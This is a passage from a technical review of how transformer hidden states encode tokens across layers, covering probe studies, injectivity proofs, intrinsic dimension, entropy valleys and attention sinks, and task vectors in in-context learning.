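Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, measured how far changes to the input moved the hidden states of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In each of 500 reviews, they replaced one token at a time with the token whose embedding was most similar, and kept the five replacements that changed the embeddings least. These were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. The average distance between the original and altered hidden states grew with depth, except at the last layer.

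Conti and colleagues conclude that deeper layers increasingly mix the input tokens. The growing distance is also evidence against BERT discarding a token's identity, because the distance would then shrink towards zero. The rate of growth is harder to interpret, because the distance is measured over the whole review and so increases as attention carries the change to other positions. It would also increase if the hidden-state vectors became longer.

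They also listed the five vocabulary items closest to the hidden state of the word "ashamed" in one review at each layer. "Ashamed" ranked first up to layer 9, followed by words such as "embarrassed" and "shame". At layer 10, the marker that separates sentences ranked first. At layer 11, "ashamed" was no longer in the top five, and at layer 12 the list included "2005", "courses" and "productive".

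This method is a lookup with no trained map. It also failed in the upper layers of the original BERT, where a linear map still worked. Fine-tuning may have made the last layer harder to decode. When Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two classification tasks, matching last-layer hidden states to those one layer below became much harder by Euclidean distance, but only slightly harder by cosine similarity.

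### Token probes in current language models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and on two models built to produce sentence embeddings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. At each layer, the probe transforms the hidden state with a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$. It then scores every vocabulary item $v$ by the cosine similarity between the result and that item's input embedding $e_v$:

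$$z = W h + b, \qquad \text{score}(v) = \frac{z \cdot e_v}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert e_v \rVert}$$

$W$ starts as the identity matrix, so the untrained probe does the same kind of direct lookup that failed in BERT's upper layers, except over the whole vocabulary. Rizwan and colleagues trained each probe on Wikipedia text, typically 3,000 passages of 50 tokens.

Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest in roughly the middle half of the network. Accuracy partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end, where, according to Rizwan and colleagues, the training objective increasingly shapes the hidden states. Voita and colleagues' next-token model showed no such recovery, but it had only six layers, and their method relied on clusters.

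The low point at mid-depth could be partly an effect of the probe, which works best when hidden states resemble the input embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues added a penalty of $10^{-6} \times \lVert W - I \rVert^2$ to keep $W$ close to the identity matrix $I$, but this penalty is too weak to explain the fall. Undoing a random rotation of all the token directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions would add only about 0.006 to the probe's loss. The starting point may matter more. Because $W$ starts at the identity, it has to change more in layers that represent tokens differently, and training may stop before it has changed enough.

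### How recoverability can rise again

The full set of hidden states never gains information about the input with depth, but a single position can, because attention can bring it from other positions. In a masked model, this could happen as follows:

- In layer 1, position 5 attends to position 4 and stores a copy of its token.
- In layers 2 and 3, position 4 takes in so much context that its own token is lost.
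- In layer 4, position 4 attends to position 5 and gets the copy back.

The token's identity disappears from position 4 and later returns, but the sequence as a whole contains it throughout. Other positions can also help recover the token when the surrounding words make it easy to guess. Voita and colleagues likewise conclude that the extra information in their masked model's top layers comes from other tokens in the context.

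In a next-token model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If position 5 copies the token from position 4, position 4 cannot copy it back. Earlier positions can supply only what the preceding text suggests about the token, for instance because the same word occurred before. The partial recovery in Llama and Gemma therefore probably has another cause. This restriction does not apply to KaLM, because its developers changed Gemma's attention to cover the whole text.

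A likely cause is that the token remains present but becomes harder and then easier to read. A token is present in a hidden state if some function, however complicated, can recover it. It is linearly accessible if a linear map can. Suppose that $s = \pm 1$ is the token and $c = \pm 1$ is some feature of the context, with all four combinations equally common:

| Depth | Hidden state | Best linear accuracy for the token |
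|---|---|---|
| Early | $(s,\; c)$ | 100% |
| Middle | $(sc,\; c)$ | 75% |
| Late | $(s,\; c)$ | 100% |

At the middle depth, the token is the product of the two numbers, since $sc \times c = s$. The token is fully present but not linearly accessible, like the answer at stage 2 of the four-state example. A feed-forward block can make both changes without attention. The first change adds $(sc - s,\; 0)$ to the hidden state. Linear accuracy falls and then rises again, although the hidden state contains the same information at every depth.

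### Whether the token is still present

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that next-token transformers almost always have this property: two different prompts give different hidden states at their last positions. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough (technically, real-analytic), so is this distance.
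2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
3. It isn't zero everywhere, because suitable weights can keep the two prompts apart. If they differ at an early position, for example, one attention head can copy the token from there.
4. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume, so the probability stays at zero during training.

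A model has a finite vocabulary and maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result extends to all of them at once. Someone could still build an exception by hand, such as by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs. They found none in any layer of six language models, with a distance below $10^{-6}$ counting as a collision. These are the smallest distances in four of the models:

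| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but prompts don't necessarily become easier to tell apart. According to *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), which describes similar tests for Llama 3 and Qwen models, such distances depend strongly on the overall scale of the hidden states, which can also grow with depth. The paper also includes a count of near-collisions, because two states can differ and still be too close to separate in practice.

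To show that the prompt can be recovered in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a search algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the hidden states at every position of one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It keeps this token and searches for the second in the same way. A 20-token prompt in GPT-2 could take about a million trials in the worst case, but SIPIT uses gradients to try the most promising candidates first. It recovered 100 such prompts without error, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour per prompt.

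Unlike a probe, SIPIT runs the model itself on each candidate and uses all the preceding tokens to identify the next one. Its success shows that the prompt is present in the hidden states, but not that a linear map or a later layer could easily read it. The theorem also implies that the last hidden state alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

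In a next-token model, the hidden state at any position is the last hidden state of the text up to that point. If the model meets the theorem's conditions, each hidden state therefore determines its own input token at every layer, and the true mutual information between them never falls. In that case, a falling estimate, like the one for Voita and colleagues' next-token model, would reflect information that the clusters don't capture.

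The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but actual models round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, also notes this difference. With rounding, some long prompts must share a hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $2^{67{,}000}$ prompts of 4,000 tokens. Such collisions may still be too rare for anyone to come across.

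Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the information is still present when a probe fails to find it. This is correct, except where rounding loses information. But their theorem also covers untrained transformers with random weights, so it can't show what a trained model does with its input. It also doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between hidden states. Probes remain useful because they measure how easily a simple function, such as part of a later layer, could recover the token.

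### Words that span several tokens

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that token identity becomes sharply harder to recover with linear probes in a specific place. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four tokens, "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much by itself. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text, at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, to identify the current token, the three before it and the one after.

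At the last token of a multi-token word or name, probe accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped steeply in the early layers. For example, a probe reading the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" would soon be unable to recover either "Star" or "Wars". The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the early layers replace the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. It makes sense for this to happen at the last token, because the model hasn't read all the pieces before then.

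The drop could instead occur because the probes saw too few tokens from names in training. Feucht and colleagues argue against this because the drop would then also appear for tokens at the start and in the middle of names. They also found that test sequences from names occurred in the probes' training text at rates similar to other test sequences, and that the drop remained after they removed the few sequences that were common there.

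To test whether this pattern can identify the units that a model treats as single words, they gave each sequence of tokens an erasure score. Let $\delta(t, i)$ be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token at position $t + i$. For a sequence of $n$ tokens that ends at position $q$, take the falls $\delta(t, -1)$ and $\delta(t, -2)$ at every position $t$ in the sequence. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the sum of the falls for tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the sum of the falls for tokens before it. The score is

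$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q, 0) + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n + 1}$$

A sequence scores high if its own tokens become hard to decode while the tokens before it don't. In an article about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequence was "dramatic", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "dram" and "atic".

The drop is clear when averaged over many words, but the score does poorly at detecting individual ones. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, and 45 percent of them were multi-token words or names. It found fewer than 2 percent of all the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or names. Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large and splits fewer words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its units are longer phrases and pieces of code.

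On ordinary text, the same probes' accuracy for the current token declined gradually through the layers of Llama-2-7b, whereas Rizwan and colleagues found a fall and partial recovery. The two studies used different models and different types of probe. Feucht and colleagues' probes learn separate weights for every vocabulary item, so they can't identify a token that is missing from their training text. Rizwan and colleagues' probes can in principle identify such a token, because they learn one map for all tokens and compare the result with the embeddings. The recovery in later layers may therefore depend on the type of probe, and training both types on the same model would show whether it does.

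### Similarity between texts that share words

Even where tokens are hard to decode, shared words still affect which texts have similar hidden states. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with sets of three texts: an anchor, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares words with the anchor but means something else. They took examples from two datasets:

| Text | CounterFact | SugarCrepe++ |
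|---|---|---|
| Anchor | "Justin Fleming was originally from" | "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" |
| Paraphrase | "Justin Fleming was native to" | "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes." |
| Distractor | "Andrew Durante is originally from" | "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes." |

Each text was represented at each layer by either the hidden state of its last token or the average over all its tokens. The vectors were scaled to length 1, and the distances between them were measured. A model passes a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Random distances would pass a third of the time, since the right pair has to be the closest of three pairs. The test covered 125,000 triplets from CounterFact and 4,752 from SugarCrepe++.

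With averaged hidden states, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while with the last hidden state it tended to stagnate or improve slowly over those layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even they often failed on SugarCrepe++. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made little difference up to about mid-depth but made the pass rate rise faster after that.

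The wording of the examples explains some of these differences. In the CounterFact example, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from". Before the first layer, their last hidden states are the same apart from any position vector, so the test is almost certain to fail. Averaging does better because the anchor shares three of its five words with the paraphrase and only two with the distractor. In the SugarCrepe++ example, the distractor shares eight of the anchor's nine words and the paraphrase only six, so averaging doesn't help in the same way.

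The two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, were almost perfect on CounterFact. This is a weak test for them because the distractor names a different person or thing. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object, and much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as "open" to "closed", or a relation, such as "inside" to "outside".

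Rizwan and colleagues report that these failures were most common at about the depth where their token probes did worst. Scores on several types of task in a sentence-embedding benchmark also dipped there. Words can affect the distance between hidden states most where they are hardest to decode, because distance and decodability are different properties. In the example with $(sc,\; c)$, a linear probe can't reliably recover the token, but two texts with the same token and context still have identical hidden states. Texts with many words in common can therefore stay close together, however the model represents those words.

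Shared wording also had a modest effect on the models' predictions. Rizwan and colleagues edited facts by changing a model's weights, then tested prompts about unrelated facts. The model's top prediction changed for 56.6 percent of the prompts worded like the edited one and for 49.3 percent of those worded differently.

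## How representations expand and compress with depth

Researchers can also measure the shape of a whole set of hidden states without labelling the states by token or task. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to describe the states locally. Matrix entropy reflects how evenly the states spread over different directions. In many next-token models, intrinsic dimension is high in the same middle layers where entropy is low, so some papers describe those layers as an expansion and others as a compression. These descriptions can both be correct because the two measures capture different properties.

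### Intrinsic dimension

A wire bent into a spiral extends in three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on it. Hidden states with 4,096 entries may likewise vary in only a few independent ways.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator infers this dimension from distances. For each point, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu = r_2 / r_1$. Suppose the points have an even density within a small region of dimension $d$. Once we know $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within $r_2/x$ is the ratio of two volumes, and volume grows as the $d$th power of the radius. For any $x \geq 1$, this gives

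$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a plane, a quarter do, and in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand. The maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

For example, the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20 give an estimate of 11.6, while 1.2, 1.5, 3.2 and 4 give 1.3. A real estimate needs far more than four points.

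The result also depends on scale. Noise adds spurious dimensions at very short distances, and curvature distorts the estimate at long ones. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, therefore use a more general estimator that compares the distances to the $k$th and $2k$th neighbours. They choose $k$ from a range where the estimate is stable.

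### Matrix entropy

To compute matrix entropy, we place the hidden states in the rows of a matrix $X$. The similarity matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of states. Its eigenvalues show how much of the states' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}$$

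Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.2.

The spiral wire has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its entropy reflects its extent along three perpendicular directions. Long vectors also affect entropy more, because the shares are based on squared length.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to two sets of vectors. Prompt entropy uses the hidden states at every position of one prompt, while dataset entropy uses the average hidden state of each prompt. One can be low while the other is high. For example, if all the tokens in a prompt had the same vector, but each prompt's vector was perpendicular to the others, prompt entropy would be zero and dataset entropy would be as high as possible.

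### The dimension peak

Valeriani and colleagues first reported in 2023 that intrinsic dimension peaks partway through a transformer. According to Cheng and colleagues, that team studied transformers for images and proteins, along with one language model on one dataset. Dimension peaked early and then fell, with less consistent signs of a second peak.

Cheng and colleagues tested five next-token models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They took sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 words long, from three collections of text, and represented each sequence by the hidden state of its last token. Intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10, although each hidden state had 4,096 entries. In four models, the first peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to 23.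 All five models had a second peak near the end, which was lower than the first except in OLMo.

When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension of the representations stayed low across all layers. In Pythia, the peak in dimension grew over successive training checkpoints. The peak therefore seems to depend on what the model learns about processing coherent text, and not on the architecture alone.

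To find out what changes at the peak, they measured whether texts that are neighbours at one layer are also neighbours at another. For each of $N$ texts, information imbalance takes the nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and finds its rank among that text's neighbours in layer $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i} \text{rank}_B\big(i,\; \text{nearest}_A(i)\big)$$

A value near 0 means that nearest neighbours in $A$ are also close neighbours in $B$. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the value is about 1.

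Texts that were neighbours at the dimension peak tended to be far apart at the first layer. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation, but the measure is based on distances between states. Token probes can recover an input token even when it no longer determines which states are close. A safer reading is that the last word largely determines which texts are neighbours at the first layer, and other content determines this at the peak.

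Hidden states also become useful for other tasks at roughly the peak. Probes for syntax and meaning, and classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments, do poorly before the peak and fairly well from there on. This contradicts a preliminary finding by Valeriani and colleagues that meaning is processed in the valley between the two peaks. Cheng and colleagues also report that models with an earlier peak predict text better, but this correlation is based on five models that also differ in training data and design.

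### Function words and content words

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, measured intrinsic dimension for individual words and grouped them by part of speech. They analysed 539 documents separately, each 1,000 to 1,500 words long. Their estimator finds each word's neighbours among all the words in the document, then combines the results for each part of speech.

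Representations of closed-class words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, generally expanded earlier and collapsed sooner than those of open-class words, such as nouns and adjectives. In Gemma-2-2B, closed-class words peaked at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peaked later. The pattern was less clear in Llama-3.2-3B, where prepositions peaked at layer 4 and determiners and pronouns at layer 9, but every part of speech had a peak at layer 15. It was also less clear in BigBird, a bidirectional encoder, where the dimension for determiners and pronouns fell over the first half of the network and then rose to a peak at layer 13, as it did for all categories.

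Vallisa and colleagues propose that function words expand because they can enter many grammatical relations, and collapse once the model has resolved the relation. This explanation is hard to apply to next-token models like Gemma and Llama, because the hidden state at "the" never receives information from the noun that follows. Its changes in later layers may instead reflect the model's prediction of that noun from the preceding text.

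A classifier that used only each word's dimension and information imbalance at every layer distinguished function words from content words with 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent when the features were shuffled. Vallisa and colleagues conclude that grammatical role shapes local geometry independently of word identity. Repetition could also explain this result. A long document may contain "the" dozens of times, and the copies all start as close neighbours because they share an embedding, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Comparing function words with content words that occur equally often in the document would separate the two explanations.

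### The entropy valley

Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy in Pythia falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. Among models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models, and it deepened during training. Prompts with many repeated tokens lowered entropy further in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it mainly in the first few layers.

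Most of the other models tested lacked this valley. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and its other measures stayed fairly level. Among five image transformers, only AIM, which predicts image patches in order, had an entropy valley. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training produces the valley by making a model discard non-local detail in its middle layers. But Mamba, a language model that predicts the next token without attention, had much flatter entropy than Pythia in their tests, so autoregressive training can't be sufficient on its own.

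Within each layer, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks were only mildly compressed, and strong compression appeared after each output was added to the residual stream. Skean and colleagues suggest that the residual connections filter out noise, but the same result would occur if the residual stream already contained one very large vector.

### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trace the valley to such a vector at the first position, which usually holds a marker for the start of the text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, they ran 7,500 mathematics problems through six models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma. The length of the hidden state at that position increased by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and prompt entropy dropped at the same layer.

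Their theorem explains why. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between the first vector and vector $i$. The squared length along the first vector's direction is

$$M + \sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The largest eigenvalue is at least this big because it is the maximum over all directions. Its share of the total is therefore at least $M/(M+R)$. When $M$ is much larger than $R$, that share is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0.

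A set of 100 perpendicular vectors, each of length 10, has an effective rank of 100. If one vector grows to length 1,000 and the rest stay the same, the effective rank falls to 1.1. If each vector represents a token, the other 99 tokens are still as different from one another as before, so a fall in prompt entropy doesn't show that the model has compressed what it represents about them. A nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension is much less sensitive to one long vector in a large set, because it uses only the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours, and few of these distances involve the long vector.

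Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the explanation by intervention. In Llama 3 8B, they removed only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and normalised entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop the long vector in more than one step. Removing a single step weakened the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

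The long vector also accounts for the recovery. Towards the end of the network, the other hidden states grow while the first one levels off or shrinks, so the ratio between them falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10, and entropy rises.

In each model, the long vector appears at the same layer whatever the prompt. We should expect this if every prompt begins with the same marker, because the first position in a next-token model can attend only to itself, so its hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the effect to one layer, after which the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction for every input.

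In the layers that follow, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The vector that a head copies from this token is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models use sinks to stop mixing information between positions while the middle layers work on a compressed representation. The evidence for the sinks is stronger than the evidence for the compressed representation. Each block normalises the vector at each position before using it, so a very long vector at the first token doesn't make the other tokens' vectors any less distinct in the block's input.

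The table shows the profiles in next-token transformers. Vallisa and colleagues compared words within one document, much as prompt entropy does, but found that dimension peaked around the middle of both Gemma and Llama. So the conflict between findings of expansion and compression comes at least partly from the measures, not only from the choice of vectors.

| Study | Vectors compared | Measure | Middle layers |
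|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of each text | Intrinsic dimension | High |
| Vallisa and colleagues | Words within one document | Intrinsic dimension by part of speech | One or more peaks |
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens in one prompt | Matrix entropy | Low |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens in one prompt | Matrix entropy | Low |

### Attraction between tokens

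Another proposed cause of compression is attention itself. In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) treat hidden states as points on a sphere and layers as steps in time. They remove the feed-forward blocks and, in the simplest case, replace every learned attention matrix with the identity. Each point $x_i$ then moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j\right), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}}$$

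where $P_i$ removes the part that would push the point off the sphere, and $\beta$ controls how strongly attention favours similar points. Every point moves towards a weighted average of all the points. Eventually they merge into one.

On the way, the points form clusters that can last a long time. When two points are at right angles, each gives the other a weight of $1/(1+e^{\beta})$, which is 0.27 for $\beta = 1$ but only 0.007 for $\beta = 5$. When $\beta$ is large, nearby points merge quickly, and the resulting clusters barely attract one another. An energy proportional to $\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$ rises throughout.

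*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests these predictions on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT applies one block over and over, so it can run for more layers than in training. The prompts include a Wikipedia paragraph, a French novel and computer code. At each layer, the post gives the fraction of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9:

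| Model | Pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, untrained | All, by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-base, trained, 12 layers as in training | Almost none |
| ALBERT-base, trained, run for longer | Nearly all |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | About 75% |
| GPT-2 Large and XL, trained | About 1–16% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained | Up to about 87–97% |

The post concludes that the architecture pulls tokens together and that training slows the collapse, and the comparisons for ALBERT-base and GPT-2 Large support this. The energy generally rose throughout the models with random weights but did not rise throughout any of the trained ones, so trained layers must do more than attract tokens to one another.

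The evidence for separate clusters is weaker. If all hidden states share a long common vector, as they do in GPT-2, unrelated tokens can have a cosine similarity above 0.9 without forming groups. The post also uses a clustering algorithm, but its minimum cluster size is two, so any sufficiently close pair can count as a cluster. The results need to be compared with random points with the same covariance, a control that reduced the apparent evidence for categories in Abrahao's audit.

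Attraction also doesn't explain the entropy valley, because the idealised model predicts that tokens keep converging, whereas entropy in trained models rises again. The valley also develops during training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that it emerged in Pythia after about 1,000 training steps, and Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found that untrained Pythia-410M has a nearly flat effective-rank profile.

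That flat profile appears to conflict with the collapse of untrained models in the LessWrong tests, but the two studies used different models and different measures. Eliasof subtracts the average hidden state before computing effective rank, while the LessWrong post computes cosine similarities without subtracting it. If an untrained network mainly adds the same growing vector to every token, the raw cosines approach 1 while the centred effective rank stays the same. Computing both measures on the same untrained models would show whether this explains the conflict.

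### Which layers represent text best

Skean and colleagues connect the entropy valley with useful representations. They used each layer of several models to produce embeddings for 32 tasks in classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks with larger next-token models and found that performance peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the layers.

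Rizwan and colleagues, whose token probes did worst in the middle layers, report nearly the opposite. On tasks from the same benchmark, performance rose at first, fell in the middle layers and recovered near the top, where most models did best. The dip came at about 40 to 60 percent of depth, where prompt entropy was lowest or had just begun to rise. They conclude that both wording and meaning are hard to read from these layers, and that meaning becomes clear only as the representation expands again.

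The choice of models could contribute to the disagreement but seems unlikely to explain all of it, since Skean and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Rizwan and colleagues tested the closely related Llama 3.2.

The mix of tasks matters more. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores dipped in the middle layers for classification, retrieval and similarity judgements, stayed almost constant across depth for reranking, and generally improved with depth for clustering. An average over classification, clustering and reranking would therefore show a weaker dip than the results for retrieval or similarity. But this doesn't explain why Skean and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers, because Rizwan and colleagues found that none of those three categories scored best there.

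Pooling, the method used to reduce many token vectors to one, also affects the curves. But in the paraphrase tests by Rizwan and colleagues, the middle layers did not perform best with either the average over tokens or the last token's hidden state, so pooling alone probably doesn't reverse the result.

Some of the conflict may come from how broadly each study describes the middle layers. A model could score well at 35 percent of depth, worse at 50 percent and well again at 70 percent. Its two best layers would fall within the range Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give, and its worst in the valley Rizwan and colleagues describe. Averaging the curves of models whose valleys occur at slightly different depths could also hide the dip. Neither explanation would account for the models that did best in their last few layers.

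Cheng and colleagues' results are compatible with either side. They claim that hidden states first become useful around the dimension peak, which covers roughly 20 to 60 percent of depth in four of the five models. Performance could still dip or improve after that point. They also tested different tasks, and their probes for syntax and meaning were non-linear, so they could find information that similarity scores miss.

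Low entropy alone doesn't explain well why representations are good or bad. In Skean and colleagues' tests, BERT and Mamba also do best at intermediate layers, although neither has Pythia's entropy valley. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in performance in a Gemma-based embedding model whose entropy stays roughly constant. Skean and colleagues also examined two versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned to produce embeddings. Both were more robust to small changes in the input than the original model, but one had higher prompt entropy than the original and the other had lower.

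Skean and colleagues report a strong association between entropy and task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. Their statistic, distance correlation, is never negative, so it can't show whether lower entropy goes with better or worse performance. Two quantities that change smoothly with depth will also tend to be associated, even if neither affects the other. To resolve the disagreement about which layers perform best, researchers would need to run the same models on the same tasks with both pooling methods, and report each type of task separately.

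### Perturbing the compressed stage

Eliasof tests by intervention whether the compressed layers matter when a model chooses an answer. The study covers 14 next-token models and 12 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. For a prompt with $T$ tokens and hidden states of $D$ entries, it subtracts the average hidden state from each row to get $\tilde H$, and computes a token covariance map:

$$C = \frac{1}{D}\,\tilde H \tilde H^{\top}$$

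This $T \times T$ matrix shows how strongly the hidden states at any two positions vary together. In all 14 models, its effective rank falls to a minimum and then rises. In the later layers, the matrix also shows stronger relations between the question and the answer options, or among the options, depending on the task. Eliasof therefore describes the process as compressing the prompt and then comparing the answers.

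The minimum can come well before the middle of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is about a ninth of the way through, while early exit identifies the correct answer most often about three quarters of the way through. The location of the minimum hardly depends on the task. Asking the model to inspect the options instead of choosing one left the compressed layers almost unchanged, and so did replacing the options with placeholders. A long vector at the first position would produce this stability. Subtracting the average doesn't remove the vector's influence, because in a long prompt the first vector remains far longer than the others.

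In one experiment, Eliasof kept only the strongest 25 percent of the map's directions at the layer of lowest rank, then ran the remaining layers. This reduced the model's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and weakened the relations between different options in late layers, relative to the relations within each option. Intervening six layers earlier or later damaged these relations less, as did two kinds of random projection of the same size.

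But Gaussian noise of the same size damaged the late relations slightly more than truncation did. Truncation reduced accuracy more than every control in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and amount of truncation. The damage peaked within one layer of the minimum in only one of the 12. The experiment shows that disturbing this part of the network affects later processing, but gives little evidence that the model depends specifically on the directions that truncation removes.

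In a further experiment, Eliasof replaced one answer option with another text of the same token length, ran the new prompt, and copied only the replacement's hidden states into the original run. The model then scored the full text of every option, including the replacement. Copying at the layer of lowest rank raised the replacement's average log-probability per token by 3.7 relative to the best original option and made it the top choice in about 10 percent of cases.

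Copying the replacement's states had an effect about 3.5 larger than copying an unrelated option's states, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 larger than altering an equally long passage elsewhere in the prompt. Part of the effect may therefore have little to do with comparing options. Language models tend to assign higher probability to text that has already appeared, so having the replacement's content somewhere in the prompt could raise its score.

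Eliasof copied the hidden states of a single option at the point of greatest measured compression, and these states still influenced the model's later preference. The content of individual options must therefore survive there in a form that later layers can use, even though the prompt as a whole has low effective rank.

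## How the task becomes compact during in-context learning

Partway through a next-token model, the last-token hidden states of prompts with worked examples form compact groups, one for each task. This is called task compression, as distinct from overall compression, which is measured without using labels. Researchers have studied it by moving hidden states from one prompt to another and by measuring how the groups tighten and loosen across layers.

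### Moving a task between prompts

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether one hidden state can replace all the examples in a prompt. For the next-letter task, their procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt with examples and a dummy query, such as a → b, b → c, f →.
2. Save the hidden state of the last arrow after some layer $L$. This is the task vector.
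3. Run the model on a prompt with only the real query, such as c →.
4. After layer $L$, replace the arrow's hidden state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model then outputs d, the saved state must have supplied the rule, because the new prompt has no examples. The dummy query ensures the saved state doesn't already contain the answer to the real query. But the saved state is a whole hidden state, so it may also contain traces of the dummy query and of particular examples.

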